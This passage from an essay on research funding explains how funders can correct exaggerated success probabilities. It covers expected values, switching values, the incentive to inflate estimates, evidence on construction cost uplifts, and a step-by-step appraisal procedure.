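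The funder has to be able to bear the failures. A funder who backs 20 independent agendas of this kind should expect one success on average, but has a 36% chance of getting none. The estimated value of success may also be too high, since the agenda's holders make that estimate as well. If success were worth $1 billion, the expected value would be $50 million, half the cost. HM Treasury recommends working out the *switching value*, the point at which a changed assumption would reverse the decision. For this agenda, the switching value is $2 billion. If success were worth less than that, the grant would not be worthwhile.

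A grant's value comes only from how much it raises the agenda's chance of success. If the agenda would have a 4% chance with other people's money alone, a grant that raises it to 5% is worth $100 million, which only just covers its cost.

Exaggeration does most harm when the funder has to choose. Suppose it can afford only one of two agendas, each costing $100 million:

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
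| Value of success | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| True chance | 5% | 2% |
| True expected value | $500 million | $300 million |
| Holder's claim | 10% | 30% |
| Expected value if the claim were true | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

A funder who takes both holders' claims at face value will choose B and give up $200 million in expected value. Even if the funder halves both claims, B still looks better, at $2.25 billion to A's $500 million. If both holders had claimed twice their true chances, the funder would have chosen A anyway. So applying the same discount to every claim can correct the total a funder expects from its agendas, but not its choice between a cautious holder and a boastful one.

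There is little evidence that anyone can reliably tell an agenda with a 2% chance of success from one with a 5% chance. When the expected values are this close, funding a cheap first test of each is probably better than arguing about the percentages.

### When holders expect a discount

If researchers know that a funder halves every probability, they have a reason to double theirs. Suppose two agendas each have a 20% chance of success. If one researcher honestly says 20% and the other says 40%, the funder records 10% for the first and the correct 20% for the second. The honest researcher is at a disadvantage, so next year both will say 40%. If the funder then divides by four, they can raise their estimates again.

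Park, as well as Cantarelli and colleagues, reports the concern that construction sponsors may submit lower cost estimates because they know an uplift will follow. There is less evidence that this happens on a large scale. If British planners had lowered their estimates enough to cancel the uplifts, large overruns should have returned, but the average overrun was 5% for projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Another fear is that managers will spend whatever contingency they receive. The typical British project in Park's sample came in about 5% under budget, so this can't have happened everywhere. The Treasury also advises departments not to hand the contingency to the project.

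This should reassure research funders only a little. A construction sponsor who submits an absurdly low cost estimate will be found out within a few years, but a researcher who reports a 20% chance of success as 40% may never be. Even if someone scores the forecast, a slightly worse Brier score is a small penalty compared with the benefit of winning a grant.

Holders gain less by exaggerating when a funder starts from a base rate than when it applies a fixed discount. In the example with 2,000 agendas, suppose the holders whose agendas fail become as confident as those whose agendas succeed, so that 95% of both groups voice confidence. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the chance of success stays at 5% however confident a holder sounds. The funder has to update its percentages, or it will keep relying on figures from a time when holders were more candid.

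Funders can also reduce, but not eliminate, the incentive to exaggerate in three ways. They can set aside money for agendas that are unlikely to succeed but would be valuable if they did, so that a researcher who estimates a 5% chance of success still has somewhere to apply. They can ask for the probability after deciding on the grant and use it only to build a track record. They can rely more on rankings and on predictions that can soon be checked.

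### A procedure for one agenda

A funder could combine these corrections as follows:

1. Write down exactly what the holder claims, by what date and on what conditions.
2. Choose two or three reference classes before asking for the holder's probability. Include abandoned projects, and note the success rate and usual delay in each.
3. Ask the holder for a probability, a date, a ranking of the parts of the agenda, and a risky prediction that someone can test cheaply.
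4. Start from the base rates. Change them very little for confidence, and more for results that a failing agenda would probably not have produced.
5. Multiply the promised time by the usual delay, unless recent projects in the field have been finishing early.
6. Get separate estimates from outside specialists who have no stake in the result, and investigate any large disagreement.
7. Work out how low the chance and the value of success could fall before the grant stopped being worthwhile. If every reference class gives the same decision, stop refining the numbers.
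8. Pay for the cheapest informative test first, with the milestone, the judge and the stopping rule in writing.
9. Record the funder's own probability, have someone else score it later, and add the result to the reference class whether the agenda succeeded or not.
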